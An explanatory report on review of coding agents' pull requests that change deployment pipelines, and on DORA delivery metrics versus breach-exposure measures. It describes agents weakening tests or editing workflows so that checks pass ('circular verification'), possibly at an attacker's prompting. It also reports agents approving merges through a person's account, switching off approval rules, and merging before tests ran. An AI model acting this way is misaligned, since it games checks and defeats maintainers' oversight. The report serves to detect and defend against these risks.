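In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) examined 26,999 merged pull requests from public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. They drew on two existing datasets. AIDev supplied 21,855 requests, all from agents, and MOSAIC-3M supplied 2,570 from agents and 2,574 from people. The six agents were Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules.

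The researchers classified every changed file by its name and location. They counted workflow files, container definitions, server set-up templates and automation scripts as deployment files. About 4.5% of the agents' requests in each dataset changed both application code and deployment files, and most of these requests changed the pipeline itself.

Mixed requests tend to be larger than others, so a direct comparison would confuse the effect of deployment files with the effect of size. The researchers therefore paired each mixed request with an application-only request from the same agent. The two had to match in programming language family, kind of location in the codebase, and whether they changed tests. Among the candidates, the researchers chose the one with the closest number of application files, and they dropped mixed requests with no close match. This left 687 pairs from AIDev and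 80 from MOSAIC-3M, plus 79 pairs of requests by people.

| Author and dataset | Files changed | Formal review by someone else | No comment or review by anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | Application only | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Agents, AIDev | Application and deployment | 53.1% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | Application only | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | Application and deployment | 36.2% | 56.2% |
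| People, MOSAIC-3M | Application only | 72.2% | 21.5% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | Application and deployment | 73.4% | 19.0% |

Between 43.1% and 56.2% of the agents' mixed requests merged without any outside comment or review, compared with 19.0% of people's. These unreviewed requests took a median of 26 minutes to merge in AIDev and just under 31 minutes in MOSAIC-3M.

Someone may still have read some of these requests. A maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting, and more than half of the matched mixed requests altered only one deployment file, which might take a few minutes to check. The researchers also excluded comments by the request's own author, so a developer who carefully checked an agent's work before merging it would not count as a reviewer.

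Adding deployment files raised the review rate in AIDev and lowered it in MOSAIC-3M. The seemingly large fall in MOSAIC-3M comes from only 80 pairs and amounts to 29 reviewed requests instead of 42. These results are weak evidence that deployment files change how careful reviewers are. The gap between agents and people is more convincing because it appears with and without deployment files.

The effect on merge time also differed between AIDev and MOSAIC-3M. In AIDev, mixed requests took 3.24 times as long to merge as the others after adjustment for size and other factors, and changes to pipeline files caused most of the delay. The median was 16.6 hours for mixed requests and 3.5 hours for the others. But the median difference within pairs was about 50 minutes, so a minority of very slow requests probably accounts for much of the gap. MOSAIC-3M showed no reliable difference. A slow merge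 is also poor evidence of careful review, since the request may be waiting for someone to fix a failed build.

The study has other important limits. All the requests date from June and July 2025, and the agents and the way people use them have changed a great deal since. The researchers counted only merged requests, so the data omit reviews in which a maintainer read a dangerous change and rejected it. AIDev also lacked file lists for 94.5% of Claude Code's requests, mostly because GitHub does not supply them for very large changes. Copilot and Codex opened three-quarters of the mixed requests that remained.

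Soualhi and Suleiman describe the missing reviews as a measurable supply-chain vulnerability. They measured how often a bad change could have passed without a second person commenting on it. They did not measure breaches or check whether the unreviewed changes contained more flaws than the reviewed ones.

### What a 63.7% cut in the odds means

The study found that agent authorship cut the odds of human review by 63.7% among requests from external contributors, who have no formal role in the project. That figure measures the change in odds; the review rate itself fell by 19.1 percentage points, from 82.7% for people's requests to 63.6% for agents'.

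The odds of review are the number of requests that received a review divided by the number that did not. They were about 4.8 to 1 for people's requests (82.7% / 17.3%) and about 1.7 to 1 for agents' requests (63.6% / 36.4%). The agents' odds were roughly 63% lower, or 63.7% lower after adjusting for size, tests and the project's popularity. Applying that percentage to the review rate itself would wrongly suggest that only 30% of agents' requests received a review, when 63.6% did. For a security team, the most useful comparison may be the share without review, which was roughly twice as high for agents' requests (36.4%) as for people's (17.3%).

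These figures cover all requests from external contributors, not just those that changed deployment files. Part of the gap may exist because GitHub treats Copilot as an outside contributor by default. If the researchers classified requests by the account that opened them, some of the "external" requests came from agents that maintainers were running.

Differences between projects may explain more of it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) compared agents' and people's requests in the same set of repositories. By their counts, at least one person reviewed about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of people's. But about a quarter of the comments people left on agents' requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% of those they left on people's requests.

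### Changes that affect their own checks

A missing review matters most when a pull request changes the checks meant to test it. Soualhi and Suleiman call this circular verification. Suppose an agent has to fix how the date library handles leap years, and one test keeps failing. The agent repairs part of the code and edits the workflow to skip that test. If the pipeline runs the edited workflow, GitHub shows a green check mark, and a maintainer who trusts it merges code that still gets some dates wrong.

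The agent could get the same result by changing the answer the test expects. It might do this through a misunderstanding or because it followed instructions in an attacker's text. Either way, it has changed what counts as passing, and only someone who compares the old test with the new one is likely to notice.

A request that changes a release script may leave every test as it was. Soualhi and Suleiman's claim that a green mark on a request that changes the pipeline gives no independent assurance is therefore too strong for some of the requests they counted. They did not report how many requests weakened a check. The mark looks the same whether or not a check was weakened, so a reviewer has to open the files to find out.

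*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of agents' commits added or changed test files, compared with 13% of other commits. Agents' test commits were also more likely to add mocks, which are stand-ins for real components (36% against 26%). A test that uses too many mocks can pass even when the real components would fail together.

Maintainers seem to regard test changes as low-risk. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that, in projects that merge some requests without review, 69% of agents' test changes received no human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. A weakened test affects every later request that relies on it, so an agent can weaken a test in one request and benefit from it in another, even though each request looks harmless.

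Circular verification also complicates the more reassuring results of Ghaleb's *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026), which used an earlier version of AIDev to examine how agents handle pipeline files. Agents rarely changed these files. Files in YAML, the format most pipelines use for their settings, made up 3.25% of agents' file changes, and only a third of those files belonged to a pipeline, or about 1.1% of all file changes. Maintainers merged 67.8% of the pull requests that changed pipeline files and 71.8% of the others.

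Builds succeeded about equally often for requests with pipeline changes (75.6%) and without them (74.9%). Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code and that most may not need extra scrutiny. The build results can't support the conclusion about scrutiny, because an agent that removes a failing check raises the success rate, and a build can succeed after an agent has given a job far more access than it needs.

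### More reviews, but few second readers

The mid-2025 figures probably come from the period when agents' work received the least review. Agarwal and colleagues collected the full history of 2,860 public repositories and found that more than half of agents' merged pull requests in mid-2025 had no human review. By February 2026, the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for people's pull requests.

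These figures count a comment by the person who ran the agent as human review, but Soualhi and Suleiman do not. The only human involved was that person in 40.1% of agents' requests and the author in 21.5% of people's requests. On average across projects over the whole period, about 75% of agents' requests and 52% of people's had no second person involved, including those with no review.

The main disagreement is therefore whether the agent's operator counts as an independent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues note that agents' work receives either more or less independent review than people's, depending on the answer. An operator who reads the change carefully can catch the effects of a hidden instruction. But the operator asked for the change and wants it to work, and an attacker who takes over the operator's account controls both the request and its review. A team should record operators'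 checks separately from reviews by a second person.

Reviewers may also check agents' changes less closely as they review more of them. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' requests in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. They also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approval of people's requests in the same projects fell over that period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. They may have trusted the agents more because the agents improved, and the study had no measure of code quality that could rule this out.

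### The load on reviewers

Surveys from 2026 suggest that reviews are lighter partly because AI generates many changes and its code takes more effort to review. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises a JetBrains survey in which teams using AI said that the volume of generated changes slows reviews. In a Sonar survey of more than 1,100 developers, 38% said that reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds of human review.

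Survey results differ on how much reviewing people do. Harness' *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026) reports that 57% of 500 engineering leaders have a person review every line of AI-generated code. In Sonar's survey, 48% of developers said they always check such code before committing it. Leaders may be describing policy, while developers describe what they actually do, although the questions also differed. In the Harness survey, 29% of leaders reported spending more time on review, while ITPro reports a figure of 81% from other Harness research. JetBrains, Sonar and Harness all sell tools for building, checking or releasing software, so they have a commercial interest in the problem.

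Company data also suggest that reviewers are overloaded. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani cites data that the analytics company Faros AI gathered from 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median review took more than five times as long, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Osmani attributes this to reviewers being unable to keep up. Agarwal and colleagues instead found a fall in unreviewed merges, but they studied agents' requests in public projects, whereas Faros AI counted all requests in its customers' teams. A team cannot assume that either trend applies to its own repository.

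### Approvals that agents submit

Even a recorded approval from a second account may not come from a person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes Bashi AI, a London startup where three engineers work with many agents. Manji, the technical lead, let agents act through Manji's own GitHub account. From 3 October 2026, every change to the main branch needed a passing test and an approval from someone other than its author. Excluding routine updates by a dependency bot, all 263 merges in the following two weeks met the rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account.

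GitHub showed these as ordinary approvals by the technical lead. Manji made some of the decisions and an agent passed them on, but Manji left others to the agent. Manji kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now tell how many of the 71 changes a person accepted.

Manji studied only one small company and had designed the process being studied. However, Manji could compare GitHub's records with the agents' own logs, which large studies of public projects usually cannot do. Those studies may therefore count some agents' approvals as human reviews. Records can also make a human review look like an agent's approval. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) examined 54 merges that an agent seemed to have approved and found that a person had finished reviewing 33 of them before a bot carried out the merge.

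Before October, agents at Bashi AI had also used the same account to switch off the approval rule around individual merges. In another incident, a merge script misread the test results and recorded four changes as passing. Three had failed their tests, and the fourth had not been tested before the merge.

### A sampling procedure

A team can find out how its own pipeline changes fare by checking its records and then asking the people involved. Someone who does not run the agents should carry out these steps, which build on Manji's method:

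1. **List the changes.** Collect every pull request merged in the past three months that altered a workflow, build script, test, deployment file or instruction file. Include all authors, because labels miss many agents: of the 657 requests that Manji linked to agents, 428 carried no marker. Include merges into side branches too. An agent at Bashi AI merged seven requests into unprotected branches in 58 seconds, six of them before their tests had started.

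2. **Check the record of each one.** Find out whether another account approved the exact version that was merged, and whether the required test passed on that version before the merge. A script can do this for every request. Count approvals by Copilot or any other known agent separately, and note any period when someone had switched off the rules.

3. **Draw a random sample.** Follow up every request that fails the second step. From the rest, pick 60 at random, or take them all if there are fewer. If 5% of the changes had no real review, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). If 12 of the 60 had no real review, the best estimate would be 20%, with a plausible range of roughly 12% to 32%.

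4. **Ask the approver.** For each sampled change, ask who made the decision, which files that person opened and what they tested. Both engineers at Bashi AI said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. People may overstate their care, so compare the answers with the times in the record. Sort the changes into four groups: a person read the pipeline files, a person checked only an agent's findings, an agent decided, or nobody can tell. Treat the last group as unreviewed.

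5. **Look for circular verification.** If a change altered tests or workflows, run the new code against the old versions on an isolated machine without credentials. A failure does not prove that something is wrong, since an intended change in behaviour can break an old test. The approver should be able to explain it, though.

6. **Compare and correct.** Calculate the unreviewed share separately for agents' and people's changes, and repeat the exercise every three months. Yu and colleagues also suggest a second look at long runs of approvals by one reviewer. If pipeline changes often lack a human reader, require approval from a named person for those files, as Soualhi and Suleiman recommend. Any change that nobody can account for needs a proper review straight away, because the next release will run it.

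## Comparing delivery metrics with measures of breach exposure

An unreviewed pipeline change that breaks nothing does not show up in the metrics many teams use to judge how well they release software. The best-known metrics, from Google Cloud's DORA research group, measure how fast a team releases changes and how often a release goes wrong. They do not measure breach exposure, which is what an attacker could reach, for how long, and how many systems or users an attack would affect.

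### The five DORA metrics

Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, gives the current definitions:

| Metric | What it measures | What it is meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| Change lead time | Time from committing a change to running it in production | How quickly finished code reaches users |
| Deployment frequency | Number of deployments in a given period | How often the team releases changes |
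| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a failed deployment | How quickly the team can repair a bad release |
| Change fail rate | Share of deployments that cause a failure in production | How often releases go wrong |
| Deployment rework rate | Share of deployments that are unplanned fixes | How much of the team's effort goes into repairs |

DORA groups the first three metrics under throughput, which is how many changes a team can move into production over a period. The last two measure instability, which is how often those deployments cause problems. By 2015 DORA had found that the best teams did well on both speed and stability, although many people believed that teams had to trade one for the other.

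Until 2023, DORA's recovery time metric covered every interruption of service, including data centre outages. That year, DORA limited it to failures caused by a software change. In 2024 it added the rework rate to test its idea that the change fail rate reflected how much work teams had to redo. Both changes make sense for studying delivery, but an attacker who uses a leaked key to steal data without deploying anything affects none of the five metrics.

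A malicious release can count as a successful deployment. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) defines a failed deployment as one that requires immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent fix. Cline's unauthorized release left the tool unchanged, so nothing prompted an intervention until somebody noticed the added script. The attacker published the release by hand, so a team that counted deployments from its pipeline's records would have missed it. If the team had counted versions on npm instead, it would have recorded a successful deployment, then changed it to a failure about eight hours later and added an unplanned fix.

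### A survey, a financial model and build records

DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals between 13 June and 21 July 2025 and found that greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput and higher instability. The 2024 survey had linked AI with lower throughput and higher instability. Of the ten outcomes the 2025 survey examined, only individual effectiveness had a stronger link with AI than instability did. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that this was no surprise, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

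These are associations in people's answers about their own work, so they don't prove that AI caused the instability. The answers are also more than a year old. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents' share of new pull requests on GitHub more than doubled between March and September 2026. Security appears in one of the ten outcomes, product performance, which combines how well a product keeps information safe with qualities such as its speed, so respondents' opinions of it are a poor substitute for breach records.

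DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) estimates what AI might be worth to an imaginary company with 500 technical staff. The company goes from 50 to 56 deployments a year, and its fail rate rises from 5% to 6%. Each failure takes four hours to repair, and each hour of downtime costs $100,000:

- Before AI: 50 × 0.05 × 4 × $100,000 = $1,000,000 a year
- With AI: 56 × 0.06 × 4 × $100,000 = $1,344,000 a year

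Downtime therefore costs an extra $344,000. Even if the failure rate stayed at 5%, the six additional deployments would add $120,000. The company still earns a 39% return on its investment in the first year, mostly because developers save time.

DORA chose these inputs for illustration and calls the calculations a "high-uncertainty estimate", so the rise from 5% to 6% is an assumption. The model's total consists of developers' time, revenue from extra features, and the cost of downtime, so a release that exposed every customer's password without interrupting the service would not change it.

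A third kind of evidence is telemetry, which CircleCI collects automatically from the pipelines it runs for other firms. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) analysed more than 28 million workflow runs from September 2025. On the main branch, 70.8% succeeded, the lowest rate in over five years. Schmitt's *5 takeaways from the State of Software Delivery Q2 Pulse report* (2026) reports that the rate had risen to 76.7% by March 2026, still below the mid-80s of 2023 and 2024 and the 90% that CircleCI recommends.

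The recovery continued in data from August 2026, which cover more than 22 million runs. CircleCI's newsletter, Confident Commit (2026), adds in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* that workflows were finishing faster and teams were repairing a broken main branch sooner. But most teams were still not releasing much faster. Since the first quarter, the number of workflows active on a typical day had grown by 40% on feature branches, where developers prepare changes, but by only 17% on the main branch.

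A successful run means that the build and its tests passed. It doesn't measure what happened in production, so a 70.8% success rate is not a 29.2% change fail rate. A failed run may have stopped a bad change, and a run can succeed because an agent removed the test that would have failed. CircleCI found that teams were running more checks per workflow, which is some evidence against a general weakening of tests, but the number of checks doesn't show how strict they are.

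CircleCI also presents its busiest 5% of teams as proof that volume and stability can grow together. Bowley, in *More code, less delivery*, finds these figures odd because the group's average pipeline takes six seconds, which is very little time to build and test an application.

| Source | Kind of evidence | Result | Breaches measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA's 2025 survey | Associations in people's answers | More AI use goes with higher throughput and higher instability | None |
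| DORA's 2026 financial model | Assumed values | An extra $344,000 a year in downtime costs | None |
| Confident Commit on August 2026 | Telemetry from pipelines | Main-branch success recovering from its low | None |

Failed builds can help expose an attack, and those at Cline and TanStack might have done so, but a monthly success rate would have shown at most a slight dip. To use failures as a security signal, someone has to investigate them individually, starting with those in release jobs.

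### Measures of exposure

A team can describe its exposure with five measures:

- **Time open** runs from the moment a flaw enters the pipeline until the team removes it.
- **Report to removal** runs from the first report of the flaw until the team removes it.
- **Time to confirmed revocation** runs from the first good reason to suspect that a credential has leaked until a test shows that it no longer works.
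- **Assets reachable** counts the things an attacker could steal or alter through the flaw.
- **Downstream installs** counts the copies of a bad release that reached other people's machines.

The dates in the Cline case give the following values:

| Measure | Period or state | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Time open | 21 December, when Cline added the agent, to 9 February, when it removed it | 50 days |
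| Report to removal | 1 January, when Khan reported the flaw, to 9 February | 39 days |
| Exposed npm token still live after the attempted rotation | 9 to 17 February | 8 more days |
| Unauthorized release available | 17 February, 3:26 to 11:30 a.m. Pacific time | About 8 hours |
| Assets reachable | Before and after 9 February | Publishing rights at three stores, then at npm only |
| Downstream installs | 17 February | About 4,000 downloads |

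The 50 days include the 39, so the unauthorized release came 50 + 8 = 58 days after the agent's arrival. For the first 11 days, nobody had reported the flaw, though a test of the new workflow might have found it. For the next 39 days, Cline had Khan's report and did not act on it. The last 8 days resulted from deleting the wrong token, a mistake that testing the old token would have revealed.

Time to confirmed revocation depends heavily on the starting date. It was 47 days from Khan's report, which described how an attacker could reach the publishing credentials, but only 8 days from the attempted rotation. The report date is the better choice, because a team that waits for proof of theft may wait until the attacker uses the credential.

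The number of days alone would also misrepresent how the danger changed. The last 8 days, when the editor extension was no longer reachable, were much less dangerous than 8 days in January, even though they ended with the attack.

Downloads are an imperfect count of installs. Security scanners and automated builds also download new packages, and one person may install a package on several machines. Still, a team can roughly estimate how many victims a future attack might have by looking up how many downloads its last ordinary release had in the first eight hours.

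The DORA metrics would have covered only the final 8 hours of the 58 days, or about 0.6% of the period. Similarly, LiteLLM's leaked master key worked for 136 days before the attacker used it, while the malicious package was available for less than two hours. In both cases, most of the team's chances to prevent the damage came before any bad release existed.

A short recovery time can also make a system seem safer than it is. LeadDev's *DORA metrics are lying to you and AI is making it worse* (2026) describes outages that ended within minutes of a rollback although nobody on the call could explain what had gone wrong. If an intruder caused the outage by deploying malicious code with a stolen credential, a rollback removes the code but leaves the credential working.

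Two exposure measures, the time a flaw stays open and the time from report to removal, also have a serious weakness. They apply only to flaws that someone has found, so a team that never looks will have nothing to record. The number of reachable assets is more useful as a routine measure because a team can count them from its map of the pipeline before anyone attacks. The same is true of the number of unreviewed pipeline changes.

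### From 50 to 200 deployments a week

Suppose a team adopts agents and goes from 50 to 200 deployments a week. That increase would be large but plausible. GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, and *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up* (Smith, 2026) reports that agents have driven a fivefold rise.

The team's change fail rate stays at 4%. Assume that each deployment contains one pull request by an agent, that 4.5% of these change the pipeline, and that half of those merge without review. The two shares are rounded from Soualhi and Suleiman's data on public projects in mid-2025. The first column applies the same shares to the old volume:

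| Per week | 50 deployments | 200 deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Failed deployments | 2 | 8 |
| Change fail rate | 4% | 4% |
| Deployments that change the pipeline | 2.25 | 9 |
| Unreviewed pipeline changes | 1.1 | 4.5 |

The last figure is 200 × 0.045 × 0.5 = 4.5. The team looks much better on DORA's metrics than before because it deploys four times as often with the same fail rate. But four times as many unreviewed pipeline changes also reach production, about 234 a year instead of 59.

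Most of these changes will be harmless. If one in 500 gave an attacker a way in, the chance of at least one such change in a year would be about 11% at the old volume (1 − 0.998^59) and about 37% at the new one (1 − 0.998^234). The one-in-500 rate is invented for illustration, since nobody has measured the real one.

The time before someone notices a bad change matters as much as the number of changes. Under Little's Law, which the operations researcher John Little published in 1961, the average number of items in a steady system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long they stay. Confident Commit uses the law to explain why unfinished work piles up, and it applies equally to unreviewed changes. If 4.5 unreviewed changes reach production each week and someone examines each after 50 days, the time Cline's flaw was open, production will contain an average of 4.5 × 50 / 7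 ≈ 32 of them. Examining each after a week would reduce the average to 4.5.

The result depends heavily on the share of changes that goes unreviewed. With the 12% that Agarwal and colleagues found for February 2026, the faster team would release 200 × 0.045 × 0.12 ≈ 1.1 unreviewed pipeline changes a week, no more than the slower team did when half went unreviewed. But the 12% figure treats a developer's check of their own agent's work as review, and it covers all requests, not just those that change the pipeline. If only a second person's check counted as review, and three-quarters of requests had none, the faster team would release 200 × 0.045 × 0.75 ≈ 6.8 a week. A team should use its own unreviewed share in the formula.

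Deployments are also only part of the pipeline's activity. According to Schmitt, the median team runs its checks on a feature branch 3.9 times for every change that reaches the main branch. At that rate, 200 deployments a week would involve 780 earlier runs (200 × 3.9), and more if some changes never merge. None of these runs counts as a deployment, but an agent or a stranger's code may run in any of them, and the attack on Cline began in a job that deployed nothing.

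### The case for DORA's metrics

In DORA's defence, it never claimed to measure security. Its 2025 report describes the five metrics as outcomes that show what is happening without explaining why. Its 2026 report does say that the metrics concern a team's ability to deliver software "safely, quickly, and efficiently". In context, "safely" refers to failed deployments, but a manager could easily take it to include security. LeadDev mainly blames organisations that treat the metrics as a full account of a system's health. In one of its examples, the fail rate stays flat while a supplier changes a rule about who can log in.

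Fast delivery also improves security. DORA lists fixing security flaws among the reasons for changing an application, and a team that needs three weeks to release anything will leave a known flaw open for at least that long. Slowing all releases would therefore be a poor response to the danger from agents.

However, lead time covers only the last part of the time a flaw stays open. Cline removed its agent within 30 minutes of Khan's article, but his report had waited 39 days by then. DORA measures lead time from when a developer commits a change, so the time a team spends ignoring a report doesn't count.

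Starting more work can also delay a fix. In Confident Commit's example, a team finishes ten changes a week and has 20 in progress, so the average change takes two weeks. If the team uses AI to work on 40 at once but still finishes only ten a week, the average rises to four weeks. A flaw whose fix waits its turn would then stay open twice as long, even though the team deploys as often as before. A separate fast route that still includes the review avoids this delay for urgent fixes.

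The greater danger is that a team judged only by speed has a reason to remove its safeguards. LiteLLM, for example, had relaxed its approval rule to release more often. DORA's metrics capture the delay a safeguard causes. If a nightly release built at 2 a.m. waits until 9 a.m. for a maintainer's approval, every change in it takes seven hours longer, and no DORA metric improves if the wait prevents an attack.

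### A joint scorecard

A team can avoid this imbalance by reporting a few delivery and exposure measures together. Seven are enough for a single page:

| Measure | What to record | How someone could game it | A check against that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment frequency | Releases per week, from the registry or production server | Split one change into several releases | Look at what a sample of releases contained |
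| Change lead time | Median time, with security fixes listed separately | Keep work out of the repository until it is nearly ready | Compare it with the date of the original request |
| Change fail rate | The percentage and the number of failures | Add trivial deployments, or describe an urgent fix as planned | Compare it with users' complaints and the record of incidents |
| Report to removal | Age of the oldest unresolved security report | Close the report as a known issue | Have someone else repeat the attack before closing it |
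| Time to confirmed revocation | Hours from first suspicion until the old credential fails a test | Start the clock late, or test a different credential | Date the start from the first warning and keep the test result |
| Assets reachable | Assets with a path from text that outsiders can write | Combine several assets into one, or leave out a path | Keep the list fixed and have an outsider redraw the map |
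| Unreviewed pipeline changes | Number per week, including those that only an agent approved | Approve without reading, or let an agent use a person's account | Ask the approvers about a random sample |

Some of these tricks happen without intent to deceive. GitHub at first closed Guan's report about Copilot as a known issue. Cline's staff believed they had revoked the right npm token, and Bashi AI's records listed an agent's approvals under the technical lead's name. The checks in the last column help against honest mistakes as well as manipulation.

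The scorecard uses counts as well as percentages because a percentage can stay the same while the number of dangerous events quadruples, as in the example. It uses the age of the oldest report because one serious flaw can be hard to see in an average that includes many minor ones. If a team closes nine reports in a day each and leaves a tenth open for 39 days, the average is 4.8 days.

Taking deployment data from the registry also lets the team match each published version to an approved workflow run and investigate any version without one. This check would have flagged Cline's unauthorized release immediately, but would have been less reliable against the attack on TanStack.

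The engineer Viktor Farcic says "every technical metric you've got is gamed" in *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), an episode of the podcast DevOps Paradox. That may be too cynical, but the temptation to game metrics grows if managers use them to decide on pay or promotion. LeadDev advises against judging a team by DORA metrics alone and suggests that each review of a critical system include an account of a recent incident. Measures of breach exposure need even more care, because a team will soon stop reporting flaws if managers penalise it for the number on its scorecard.

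The seven measures should also stay separate. In a combined score, a faster lead time could offset a leaked credential that still works, so the team would appear to be improving even though an attacker could publish its software. A leaked credential that still works or an old, unanswered report needs attention however good the other figures are.
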